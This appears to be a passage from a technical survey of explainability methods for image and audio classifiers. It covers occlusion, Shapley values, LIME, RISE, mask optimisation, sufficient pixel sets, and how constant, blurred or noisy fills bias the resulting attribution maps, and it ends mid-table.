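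Regions can also come from a model that recognises objects. *Less is More* (2025) recommends Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, as one option, but adjusts the model's output because the regions may overlap. In medical scans, whole organs can serve as regions. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that the scores then follow the organ boundaries. Doctors can easily read such a map, but it can't show which part of an organ mattered.

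A region that fits an object closely can leave the object's shape visible after it is filled in. If a superpixel follows the outline of a dog, filling it with grey leaves a dog-shaped silhouette. If the model recognises the silhouette, the score stays high and the dog gets too little credit. An outline can also suggest something that was never in the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. Square patches don't trace the object, but they add straight edges of their own. The size and shape of the regions affect how reliable the resulting ranking is.

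### Evidence that appears twice

A model might return 1 for "dog" if it detects a muzzle or a collar, and 0 if it detects neither. In a picture with both, covering either one alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is still visible. Covering one region at a time therefore gives both cues a score of 0, although they are the only parts of the picture that matter. Covering both at once lowers the output from 1 to 0.

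The Shapley value avoids this failure by averaging each cue's contribution over the orders in which the cues could return. If the muzzle returns first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the collar adds nothing. If the collar returns first, the contributions are reversed. Each cue therefore scores 1/2. This equal split follows from a defining property of Shapley values, described in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), that two features receive the same value if they make the same difference to every combination of the others.

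However, the Shapley value loses a distinction that occlusion makes. Compare the first model with one that needs both cues:

| Model | Drop from covering one cue alone | Shapley value of each cue |
|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both cues are needed | 1 | 1/2 |

If a region has a high Shapley value but removing it alone doesn't lower the model's score, a researcher has good reason to suspect that another region contains the same evidence. The researcher can test this by covering both regions together.

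Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses only the combination in which all the other features are present. They add that the estimate is unbiased if the patch is independent of the rest of the image, but the example shows that independence isn't enough. Muzzles and collars could occur independently across the whole dataset, and covering one of them would still give 0 instead of 1/2. The discrepancy comes from how the model combines the cues. Occlusion and the Shapley value agree if the effects of the regions are additive.

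Small regions create the same problem. If a nose is divided into hundreds of tiny regions, each contains nearly the same evidence, so the model can do without any one of them.

### What Shapley values cost

For an image with d regions, let v(S) be the model's score when only the regions in the set S are visible. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the Shapley value of region i as

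φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S.

The factorials give every size of S the same total weight, 1/d. With 50 regions, ordinary occlusion, which leaves the other 49 visible, supplies one-fiftieth of the score. The case where no other region is visible supplies another fiftieth. The test images are about half covered on average, and roughly a fifth of the weight falls on images that are more than 80% fill. Those images look very little like photographs, so the score depends heavily on how the model responds to off-distribution inputs.

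An exact calculation with 50 regions would need 2^50 images, about 10^15, which would take more than 35,000 years at a thousand images per second. In practice, researchers sample. For example, they draw random orders and uncover the regions in each order one by one, recording how much each region changes the score. Each order takes 49 partly covered images, and all the orders share the original and the fully covered image, so 100 orders take 4,902 runs. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

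The scores also depend on where the region boundaries fall. Suppose that either the muzzle or the collar is enough for the model. If each is a single region, each scores 1/2. If the segmentation splits the collar in two and the model needs both halves to recognise it, the muzzle scores 2/3 and each half of the collar scores 1/6, or 1/3 in total, even though the model and the picture are the same.

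### LIME's weighted linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which approximates the model near one input by a much simpler one. For images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the image into d superpixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of them and record the model's score. Repeat this many times.
3. Give each test image a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
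4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. The coefficients are the attributions.

If z_i is 1 when superpixel i is visible and 0 when it is grey, and x_z is the resulting image, the fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) · [f(x_z) − (w_0 + w_1z_1 + … + w_dz_d)]²,

with weights π(z) = exp(−D(x, x_z)²/σ²). Here D is the distance between the two images, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of nonzero coefficients so that people can read the result. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the software's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 test images.

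If LIME chooses evenly among all possible selections of superpixels to grey out, nearly every test image has between 15 and 35 of its 50 superpixels greyed out. The weights are supposed to keep the explanation local, but even an image with only 15 grey superpixels isn't close to the original in any ordinary sense.

The width σ also affects how much credit duplicated evidence gets. In the muzzle-or-collar example there are four possible images. If all four have equal weight, the fitted coefficients are 1/2 each, like the Shapley values. If the original has weight 1, each image with one cue covered has weight 0.37, and the image with both covered has weight 0.14, the coefficients fall to 0.27. As σ shrinks further, the image with both cues covered has less and less influence on the fit, and the coefficients approach 0, the value occlusion gives. Two people could run LIME on the same model and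 disagree about whether the muzzle matters because they chose different widths.

With equal weights, the fitted formula also predicts 1.25 for the original image, a value no probability can take. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of weights removes such errors and makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives a test image with s visible regions the weight

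(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of d. The weight is infinite when all or none of the regions are visible, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on those two images. With 50 regions, all the images with just one region visible have a combined weight of 1, and so do all those with just one region covered. All the images with 25 visible regions together have a weight of only 0.08. Kernel SHAP thus puts the most weight on pictures that are almost intact or almost entirely fill.

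Ribeiro and colleagues mention two limits of LIME. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will describe it well, though a large fitting error gives some warning of this. LIME also can't show that a model relies on a property of the whole image. For example, no choice of superpixels can reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned. LIME's coefficients can also change with the colour of the fill.

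### RISE's average over random masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, doesn't use superpixels or fit a formula. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that left it visible:

S(u) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1] ≈ [1/(N·E[M])] · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(u).

Here u is a pixel, M is a random mask with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average mask value.

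To make a mask, RISE switches each cell of a 7×7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image with smooth transitions between cells, and crops it at a random offset. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks from 2^50,176 to 2^49 and avoids the erratic changes in output that can occur when every pixel is masked independently. Because the offset is random, the cell boundaries don't follow any object. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses similar settings, applying 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid to pictures of manufactured parts.

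One of the original maps shows why a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The network recognised only the white sheep as sheep, and the evidence for "cow" came from a black one.

If each cue in the muzzle-or-collar model fits inside one cell, the pixels of both cues score 1. Every other pixel scores 0.75, because three of the four combinations of visible and hidden cues produce the output 1. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rest of the map. The background score is the model's average output on half-hidden pictures, not evidence that the background matters. It also varies by chance from pixel to pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with this noise still visible in the background, and report that it is worst when the objects differ in size.

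RISE dims about half of each image, nearly always between a third and two-thirds. The smooth transitions avoid sharp edges, but few training photographs have large dark blotches over half their area. RISE gets all its evidence from such images, whereas occlusion leaves over 90% of the picture intact.

### Searching for the smallest mask

Instead of averaging over many masks, a researcher can search for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define two versions of the search. Let m(u) be 1 where the picture stays visible and 0 where the fill replaces it, and let x_m be the resulting image. The deletion mask minimises

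λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f(x_m),

so it hides as little as possible while lowering the score as much as possible. The preservation mask minimises

λ · Σ_u m(u) − f(x_m),

so it shows as little as possible while keeping the score high. The constant λ sets the price of each pixel. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) calls the two results the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region.

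For the muzzle-or-collar model, the deletion mask has to hide both cues, while the preservation mask shows only one and doesn't reveal that the other would also have been enough. If the model needs both cues, the deletion mask hides one and the preservation mask shows both. Together, the masks distinguish these two cases, which the Shapley value can't do. A deletion mask also usually stays closer to a real image, because it leaves most of the photograph intact, while a preservation mask replaces most of it.

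The search uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each mask value would affect the score and adjusts all the values together. Attackers use the same technique to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. With one free value per pixel, a 224×224 mask has 50,176 values to adjust, and the easiest way to lower the score may be to create a pattern that disrupts the network. In two examples from Fong and Vedaldi, one mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole untouched but had sharp marks in the sky. Both masks lowered the score, but they showed where the network was vulnerable rather than which parts of the image it had used as evidence. Random masks seldom contain such patterns because they aren't adjusted to lower the score.

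Fong and Vedaldi restrict the search in three ways. They define the mask on a coarse 28×28 grid, which leaves 784 values to adjust. They add a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring values. They also shift the image by a few pixels at random during the search, so that the search doesn't favour a pattern that works only in one exact position. With these restrictions, the masks often covered a recognisable part of the object, such as the face of a Pekingese or the upper half of a truck. As a check, Fong and Vedaldi covered the truck's back bumper, which another attribution method had highlighted, and the score rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

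The result still depends on λ and on the strength of the smoothness penalty, and there is no natural way to weigh a drop in probability against a number of pixels. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) therefore fixes the visible area in advance. For each of six areas between 5% and 80% of the image, the method searches for the smooth mask that gives the highest score. It then reports the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask values and penalises any difference from a list with the right number of zeros followed by ones. To enforce smoothness, it builds the mask from soft-edged discs, so the mask can't change faster than the edge of a disc.

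When Fong and colleagues blurred all but the best 15% of a photograph of a porcupine, the image scored higher for "porcupine" than the original did. They measured the class score before the softmax step, so competition between classes can't explain the increase. The blurred 85% may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the blur itself may have helped. A high score on a small region therefore doesn't prove that the region supplied all the evidence in the original photograph.

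Fong and colleagues state that no smaller mask would reach the same score. This is true only among masks as smooth as theirs, and only if the search found the true optimum, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Smoothness makes exploitative patterns harder to form but doesn't rule them out.

### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

Recent work formally defines the smallest sufficient region as a minimal sufficient pixel set. The model still gives the original top class when a fill replaces every pixel outside this set, but loses that class if any pixels are dropped from the set. Finding such a set exactly is computationally intractable, so researchers approximate it with tools such as ReX, which is based on work by Chockler and colleagues.

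ReX divides the image into four regions and tests every combination of covered and visible ones. It gives each region a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be covered before covering this one changes the class. In the muzzle-or-collar example, k is 1 and each cue scores 1/2. If the model needs both cues, k is 0 and each scores 1. ReX then splits the responsible regions into smaller ones and repeats the test. It averages the results over 20 random starting divisions, which handles content that straddles four quadrants. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

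Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 image classifiers on 1,000 photographs. The average pixel set covered about 5% of the image for the models with the smallest sets and 25% for those with the largest. Different models also relied on different pixels. Among the best models of each of five types, the average overlap between two models' sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical. Sets for misclassified pictures were slightly larger, by 2.6% of the image.

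Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. But they also point out that virtually every image ReX tests is off-distribution, since the fill replaces most of it. The more the fill disrupts a model's predictions, the more of the original image the model needs to recover the class. The size of a set thus depends on both how concentrated the model's evidence is and how much the fill disrupts its predictions, and this experiment can't separate the two.

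A sufficient set of pixels can also leave the network with little confidence in the class, and revealing more of the image can change the answer. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found that about 4% of the pixels was enough on average. In one image, the network's confidence in "washbasin" fell from 0.60 to 0.04 when it saw only the sufficient set, though it still ranked that class first. In another, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but revealing at most 20 more changed the answer to "newt", and the whole photograph was again classified as "ladybug".

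One remedy is to require more confidence. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) accepts a set of superpixels only if the set reaches 90% of the original score. It also searches for several such sets per image, which helps reveal duplicated evidence. Kelly and Chockler define a complete set, which must preserve the class when shown alone and change it when removed. If the set must also match the original confidence, it takes up about 53% of the image on average. The difference between 4% and 53% shows how much of a photograph can affect the prediction without being needed for the class.

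Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use these sets to study classifiers of brain scans and skin lesions, but note that the sets are less informative when a scan is classified as healthy. Covering parts of a scan can help locate a tumour, but no particular region shows that a scan has none.

The fill can determine which pixels count as sufficient. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) used several constant fills to compute sufficient pixel sets for photographs of an ibex and a platypus. The network still classified the images as "ibex" and "platypus", although none of those sets contained any part of the animal.

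## Filling with a constant colour

A constant colour is the oldest fill. It needs no second model, takes almost no time to compute and gives the same result on every run. People usually choose a colour they think is neutral, but the arguments for the common choices depend on conditions that most classifiers and images don't meet.

### Black, grey, the mean and the median

The argument for filling with black comes from linear models. If f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, setting x_i to 0 deletes the term w_ix_i and leaves the other terms unchanged, so a zero input has the same effect as a missing one. Deep networks instead add constants at each layer and combine neighbouring pixels, so a black pixel next to a bright one produces an edge. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, therefore call the choice of black arbitrary for a network with added constants or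 a partly covered image.

The colour that zero stands for also depends on whether the program inserts it before or after preprocessing. For most ImageNet networks, preprocessing subtracts the average pixel and divides by the standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average pixel is (0.485, 0.456, 0.406), which *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* describes as grey. A zero inserted after preprocessing is this grey, while a zero inserted before it is black, which reaches the network as a value about two standard deviations below average. "Filling with zeros" could therefore mean either colour in a study, and for ImageNet a grey patch and a dataset-mean patch are often the same thing.

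A black fill also fails to remove dark content. Covering a black cat with a black patch changes few pixel values, so the network's score may barely change even if the network depends on the cat. Sarpong and Commey describe the same fault in gradient-based methods that use a black image as the baseline, where a pixel's attribution mixes its importance with its distance from zero.

The dataset mean is the single value with the smallest average squared difference from the real pixels. Sarpong and Commey say that it lies on or near the real data but warn that it can still be highly atypical. Each pixel in a mean-coloured square may be ordinary even if the flat square as a whole is unusual.

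The dataset mean also often favours the most common class, according to *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a paper on classifying microscope slides of tissue. If nine out of ten samples are healthy, the mean will be close to a healthy sample, so using it as the fill replaces a tumour with something like healthy tissue.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, cover parts of bird photographs with the median of each colour channel in the training set. They use the median to reduce the off-distribution effects that zeros can cause. The median is also less sensitive to extreme values than the mean, so a few overexposed photographs hardly change it. But if more than half the voxels in a set of scans are empty background, the median is the background value, and a median fill is the same as a black one.

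### Content that shows through the fill

Some versions of LIME fill each superpixel with its own mean colour instead of using one colour for the whole image. Sokol and Flach (2020) show in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that this can hide very little. A network classified a photograph as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they covered every superpixel but one with its own mean colour, the probability was still 77%, but when they used black it fell to 9%. The mean colours of many small superpixels form a coarse copy of the photograph, including most of its outlines, so someone who saw only the 77% result might wrongly conclude that the covered parts hardly mattered.

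Sokol and Flach repeated the comparison on 100 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 5 to 40 superpixels. They tried six fixed colours, a random colour for each superpixel and each superpixel's own mean colour. As they covered more of the image, they recorded the squared change in the probability of the original class. The own-mean fill changed the probability least, and its gap from the other fills widened as the superpixels got smaller, because small superpixels are already nearly uniform in colour. The other seven fills had similar effects.

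Sokol and Flach advise against the own-mean fill, and the results support them. However, they count a larger change as more effective removal, and a fill that misleads the network also produces a larger change, so the experiment can't show that the fixed colours are neutral. They also point out that a solid fill assumes that no class is biased towards its colour. A green patch, for example, could add evidence for an animal that usually appears on grass.

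Using one colour throughout does hide the boundary between two covered neighbours, but the edges around the covered area remain.

### Scans in which zero is a finding

In medical scans, a pixel value is often a measurement, so a constant fill can change what the scan shows about the patient. For example, a PET scan measures how much of a radioactive tracer each part of the body takes up. The usual tracer for cancer is a form of sugar that many tumours absorb quickly. Filling a region with zero makes it look like tissue that took up no tracer.

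In *Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma*, Ferrández, Wiegers and colleagues (2025) trained networks on PET scans to predict whether a patient's lymphoma would progress within two years. To make occlusion maps, they moved a cube of 5×5×5 voxels, 2 cm along each side, through the scan without overlap and set the values inside it to 0. These zeros add a finding to the scan over both tumour and liver. Over a tumour, they produce the scan of a patient who lacks that part of the tumour. Over the liver, where the study's quality rules required an average uptake between 1.3 and 3.0, they produce a hole in tissue that normally absorbs some tracer.

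A doctor may well want to know how the prediction would change without a particular tumour, but the fill doesn't test all regions equally. Ferrández and colleagues divided the uptake values by 40 before giving them to the network, so zeroing a tumour voxel with an uptake of 20 changes the input by 0.5, while zeroing a liver voxel with an uptake of 2 changes it by only 0.05. The regions with the strongest contributions always lay in or near tumours. The network probably uses the tumours, but the maps are weak evidence that it ignores tissue with low uptake, because the fill barely changed that tissue.

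The study also trained a network on scans that showed only the lesions. Large areas without signal were normal in its training data, and a scan with one lesion set to zero looks much like a scan from a patient with fewer lesions. Filling a lesion with zeros is therefore less of a problem in these scans than in whole-body scans.

Zero can also be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus while a person swallows. In some patients, the normal pressure waves are absent, so the important region already has low values and filling it with zeros barely changes it. Its occlusion score will be close to zero even if the whole diagnosis depends on it. In a healthy recording, the same fill would erase the normal waves and create the sign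 of disease. Chest X-rays of a collapsed lung raise a similar problem, because the sign can be a missing lung boundary.

Geiger and colleagues study integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. The reference image has the same role as a fill. They distinguish two standards for it. "Basic missingness" requires the model's score for the class in question to be close to neutral. "Semantic missingness" also requires the reference to be realistic and close to the original input. An entirely black X-ray may meet the first standard, but it isn't realistic, so a low score for the disease isn't enough to make a fill neutral.

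### Photographs that turn into crosswords

A network can respond to black even though black has no fixed meaning in an ordinary photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examined the assumptions behind different reference images and linked them to "missingness", the absence of a feature. Jain and colleagues later used the term "missingness bias" for the distortion caused by a network's response to the fill, and measured it in several ways.

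They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and divided each into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. They removed patches in one of three orders: random, most salient first, or least salient first. They mainly compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. For the ResNet they painted the patches black, while for the transformer they used token dropping, which leaves the patches out of the input sequence.

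On intact photographs, the ResNet's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. With half of each image blacked out, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black squares scattered on a regular grid look rather like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the pattern of the mask. In one example, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer predicted either "flatworm" or a related class, "sea slug".

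The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't explain all of the changes. Jain and colleagues also measured how close the new predictions were to the original ones in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture.

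The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also painted black patches over the transformer's images. The transformer's bias was larger than with token dropping but still much smaller than the ResNet's. Much of the difference therefore came from the network rather than the method of removal.

The ResNet's results were similar when the fill colour was the dataset mean or a random colour for each image. The bias also appeared with superpixels and with square patches of other sizes, though it was smaller for very large patches. Other convolutional networks, including Inception v3 and VGG-16, gave similar results.

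In another test, closer to ordinary use, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether networks still detected the same other objects. As in the main comparison, they used black for the ResNet and token dropping for the transformer. The ResNet's predictions about those objects changed more often than the transformer's. Some changes are reasonable, since a tennis racket is less likely in a picture without a player. But both networks lost that evidence, so its loss doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

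These results are most relevant to LIME, RISE and other methods that hide about half of the image at once. They are weaker evidence against ordinary occlusion, which covers much less of the image.

### LIME maps made with eight colours

If black, white and red all simulated absence, LIME would give roughly the same map with each of them. Jain and colleagues tested this with the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For every image, they ran LIME with each colour and selected the highest-scoring patches. They then compared the selections for all 28 pairs of colours using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

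Two random selections of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches on average, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. For the ResNet, maps made with different colours agreed only slightly better than random maps. Fixed colours may therefore lower a class's probability by similar amounts on average and still produce maps that highlight different regions, which the experiment by Sokol and Flach couldn't show.

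The colour doesn't matter this much in every system. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) varied the patch colour in occlusion maps that show which parts of two faces a network treats as similar. Black patches gave the weakest map, while grey, white and noisy patches differed only slightly. The maps were made with sliding patches, which leave most of the face visible.

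Jain and colleagues then checked whether LIME maps could at least identify patches the ResNet needed. They removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. A good map should change it sooner than a poor one. They compared four maps for each image:

- LIME's map for the network under test
- LIME's map for a second network with the same architecture but a different random start
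- LIME's map for the other architecture
- a random map

On the ResNet, all four maps changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the network's own map had the largest effect, followed by the map from its twin, and the other two had little effect.

The ResNet's LIME maps may have had some value despite the result of this test, which also painted patches black. The fill may have changed the predictions before the importance of the removed patches could make a difference. Jain and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits their finding that the maps became distinguishable from random ones on a ResNet retrained with blacked-out patches. The learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi also did no better than random maps when Jain and colleagues applied them to the standard ResNet with black as the fill.

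### Measuring the shift in predictions

A single number can summarise missingness bias. Let Q(c) be the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and P(c) the share after random masking. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) · ln[P(c)/Q(c)],

which is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

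For example, suppose a model divides intact scans equally between "tumour" and "healthy", but calls 80% of the masked scans healthy and 20% tumours. The bias is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats.

Jain and colleagues used entropy instead, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread. The entropy is 0.69 nats for the equal split and 0.50 for the 80/20 split, a fall of 0.19. The two measures always agree this way when the predictions on intact images are evenly spread, as they roughly are for ImageNet. The measures can differ in a hospital dataset where most scans are healthy. KL divergence is the better choice there because it compares the masked predictions with the original ones.

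The divergence has two limitations. First, it misses errors that cancel out. If masking changed half the tumour predictions to healthy and the same number of healthy predictions to tumour, the share of each class would stay the same and the divergence would be zero. Second, some of the shift may be justified. If 50 of 100 scans contain a tumour and the mask completely hides 15 of them, a sensible model might call 65 scans healthy. This gives a divergence of about 0.05 nats, even though the model handled the visible evidence correctly. Where possible, it is therefore better to measure the shift on masks that leave the important content visible.

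### A tumour that the network stops detecting

The 2026 paper that uses this measure gives an example from brain scans. A vision transformer fine-tuned to recognise tumours classified scans in which masked patches were filled with black. It correctly predicted "tumor" for an intact scan and for a version showing only some of the relevant patches. But when the researchers masked irrelevant patches instead, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

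The shift also appeared across the dataset. As more patches were masked, predictions moved towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches where tumours were most likely to be. An occlusion map could therefore show healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour, because covering that tissue lowers the tumour score.

The ImageNet transformer in Jain's comparison was fairly resistant to black patches, but this one changed its diagnosis, so the architecture alone doesn't protect a model. Replacing black with the dataset's average colour had an inconsistent effect on the bias. The paper's own remedy, MCal, keeps the fill and corrects the model's outputs.

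### Three fills for sound

The content of a fill is easier to interpret in audio, because the classes include silence, hum and noise. Many sound classifiers take a spectrogram as input, a grid of each frequency's strength at each moment, and researchers occlude parts of it much as they would an image. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) compared three fills on 1,100 clips: zeros, the average level of each frequency over the clip, and random noise scaled to that level.

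They first covered each clip completely. A neutral fill should have favoured no class, but the networks predicted a recognisable sound for every fill. The table gives the most common top prediction, with the average confidence in brackets. AST is a transformer, and the two PANNs networks are convolutional.

| Classifier | Zeros | Average level | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Silence (0.61) | Mains hum (0.69) | White noise (0.47) |
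| PANNs, trained without masking | Silence (0.33) | Buzzer (0.22) | White noise (0.34) |
| PANNs, trained with masking | Music (0.19) | Sine wave (0.51) | Static (0.23) |

Filling a spectrogram with zeros produces silence, but filling each frequency with its average level produces a steady drone. The average therefore doesn't represent an absence of sound, even though it is in the middle of the data.

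García-Peguinho and colleagues then covered about half of each clip at a time. They treated the model's log-odds for all 527 classes as a point and drew a straight line from the point for the fully covered clip to the point for the original. For partly covered clips, the part of the movement at right angles to this line was 41% to 77% as long as the total movement, depending on the model and the fill. The outputs would have stayed near the line if covering a clip simply weakened its content. An attribution method that tracks only one class can't detect most of the movement away from the line.

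Some sideways movement would occur even with a perfect fill, because hiding a dog's bark and hiding the rain behind it should affect different classes. But all three fills used the same masks, and the pattern of movement differed for each combination of model and fill, so the covered content alone can't explain the differences.

The two PANNs networks share the same training data, but only one was trained with random strips of its spectrograms set to zero. This masking made the network steadier mainly for the fill used in training. With zeros as the fill, it roughly halved the variation in sideways movement within a clip, from 14.6 to 7.5, but it made little difference with the other two fills.

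### The same grey patch on two ResNets

Image classifiers can also become less sensitive to flat patches through training. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50 networks. One was the standard version from the torchvision software library. The other came from the timm library, which trains with much heavier augmentation, meaning many kinds of random changes to the training images.

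Blücher and colleagues covered randomly chosen superpixels with the dataset's mean colour and tracked the probability of the class each network had originally predicted. The standard network's probability fell steeply, while the timm network still predicted the correct class with confidence when much of the image was covered. They conclude that the timm network had learned to ignore uninformative flat patches and use the rest of the image. The two networks differed just as much when the fill colour came from the image itself.

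Jain and colleagues trained their main networks with only random crops and horizontal flips, so the shift towards crosswords and mazes is best established for lightly augmented networks. Some ResNets may not fail in this way, and a grey patch may still be unsafe for some heavily augmented ones.

A high probability for the original class doesn't prove that the removal was clean. Blücher and colleagues found that, with simple fills, superpixels that followed the outlines of objects raised this probability, which is consistent with the outlines revealing the object.

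Still, the two ResNets responded very differently to the same kind of covered image, so missingness bias depends on the combination of fill and model. People can't judge a fill just by looking at it. A photograph covered in grey patches looks equally unnatural whichever network it is for, but the patches caused problems for only one of these two.

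## Filling with blur or noise

Blurring a region avoids the hard-edged patch of colour that a constant fill creates, and it keeps the picture closer to the original. Fong and Vedaldi wanted a change that could plausibly happen when someone takes a photograph. They considered an average colour, random noise and blur, and made blur their default because the other two can more easily produce sharp colour contrasts that trigger errors in a network.

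Blur made such errors less likely but didn't rule them out. The mask that left sharp marks in the sky used a constant fill, but the swirls along the rim of the cup appeared when Fong and Vedaldi applied all three fills together, including blur.

The usual blur is Gaussian, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. Fong and Vedaldi used σ = 10. The weights add up to one, so the blur spreads light and colour around but hardly changes their total. It may therefore remove too little, or the network may respond to the soft patch as something new.

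### How much contrast survives

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from fine stripes to gradual shading. Gaussian blur leaves each pattern in place and multiplies its contrast by

exp(−σ²ω²/2),

where ω is the pattern's angular frequency. This is 2π divided by the period, the distance from one bright band to the next. With σ = 10, stripes with a period of 20 pixels have ω = 0.314 and keep exp(−4.93), or 0.7%, of their contrast. Shading with a period of 200 pixels has ω = 0.0314 and keeps exp(−0.049), or 95%.

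| σ (pixels) | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 | Period 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 45% | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 4% | 45% | 82% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% | 45% |

Blurring a clear sky barely changes it, because the sky is almost entirely gradual shading. The sky's attribution score will therefore be close to zero even if the model uses the sky to recognise an aeroplane.

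Blurring gives finely textured regions higher scores than smooth ones, even when the model relies on both equally. Suppose a linear model depends equally on stripes with a period of 20 pixels in one region and shading with a period of 200 pixels in another, both at the same contrast. Blurring removes 99% of the stripes' contribution but only 5% of the shading's, so the stripes score about twenty times as high.

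Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe the same bias in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, where they use a blurred copy as the reference image for integrated gradients. That method multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the difference between the pixel and the same pixel in the reference image. If a pixel resembles its neighbours, blurring barely changes it, so the difference and the attribution are close to zero. Readers can vary σ in the article's interactive maps and see the effect.

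Two blurs with the same σ can also differ in strength if their windows differ in width. Jain and colleagues used σ = 10 with a window 21 pixels wide, which cuts off the weights only one σ from the centre. If the software rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, shading with a period of 50 pixels keeps 77% of its contrast instead of the 45% the formula gives. The formula is accurate only if the window extends about three σ on each side, which for σ = 10 means a width of about 61 pixels.

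For mask values between 0 and 1, Fong and Vedaldi use a narrower blur, while Agarwal and Nguyen mix the original image with a fully blurred copy. If the full blur has σ = 10, halving its width leaves 29% of the contrast in 20-pixel stripes, while an equal mixture leaves 50%.

### What a classifier can still recognise

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen compared four ways of filling the space left by a removed object. They used a segmentation model to outline the birds in 1,000 photographs and filled the outlines using each method. One method was inpainting, in which a second model generates content to fit the surroundings. They then ran Inception-v3, a standard classifier, on the results. The last column gives the structural similarity to the original photograph, where 1 means identical.

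| Fill inside the outline | Classified correctly | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original bird) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
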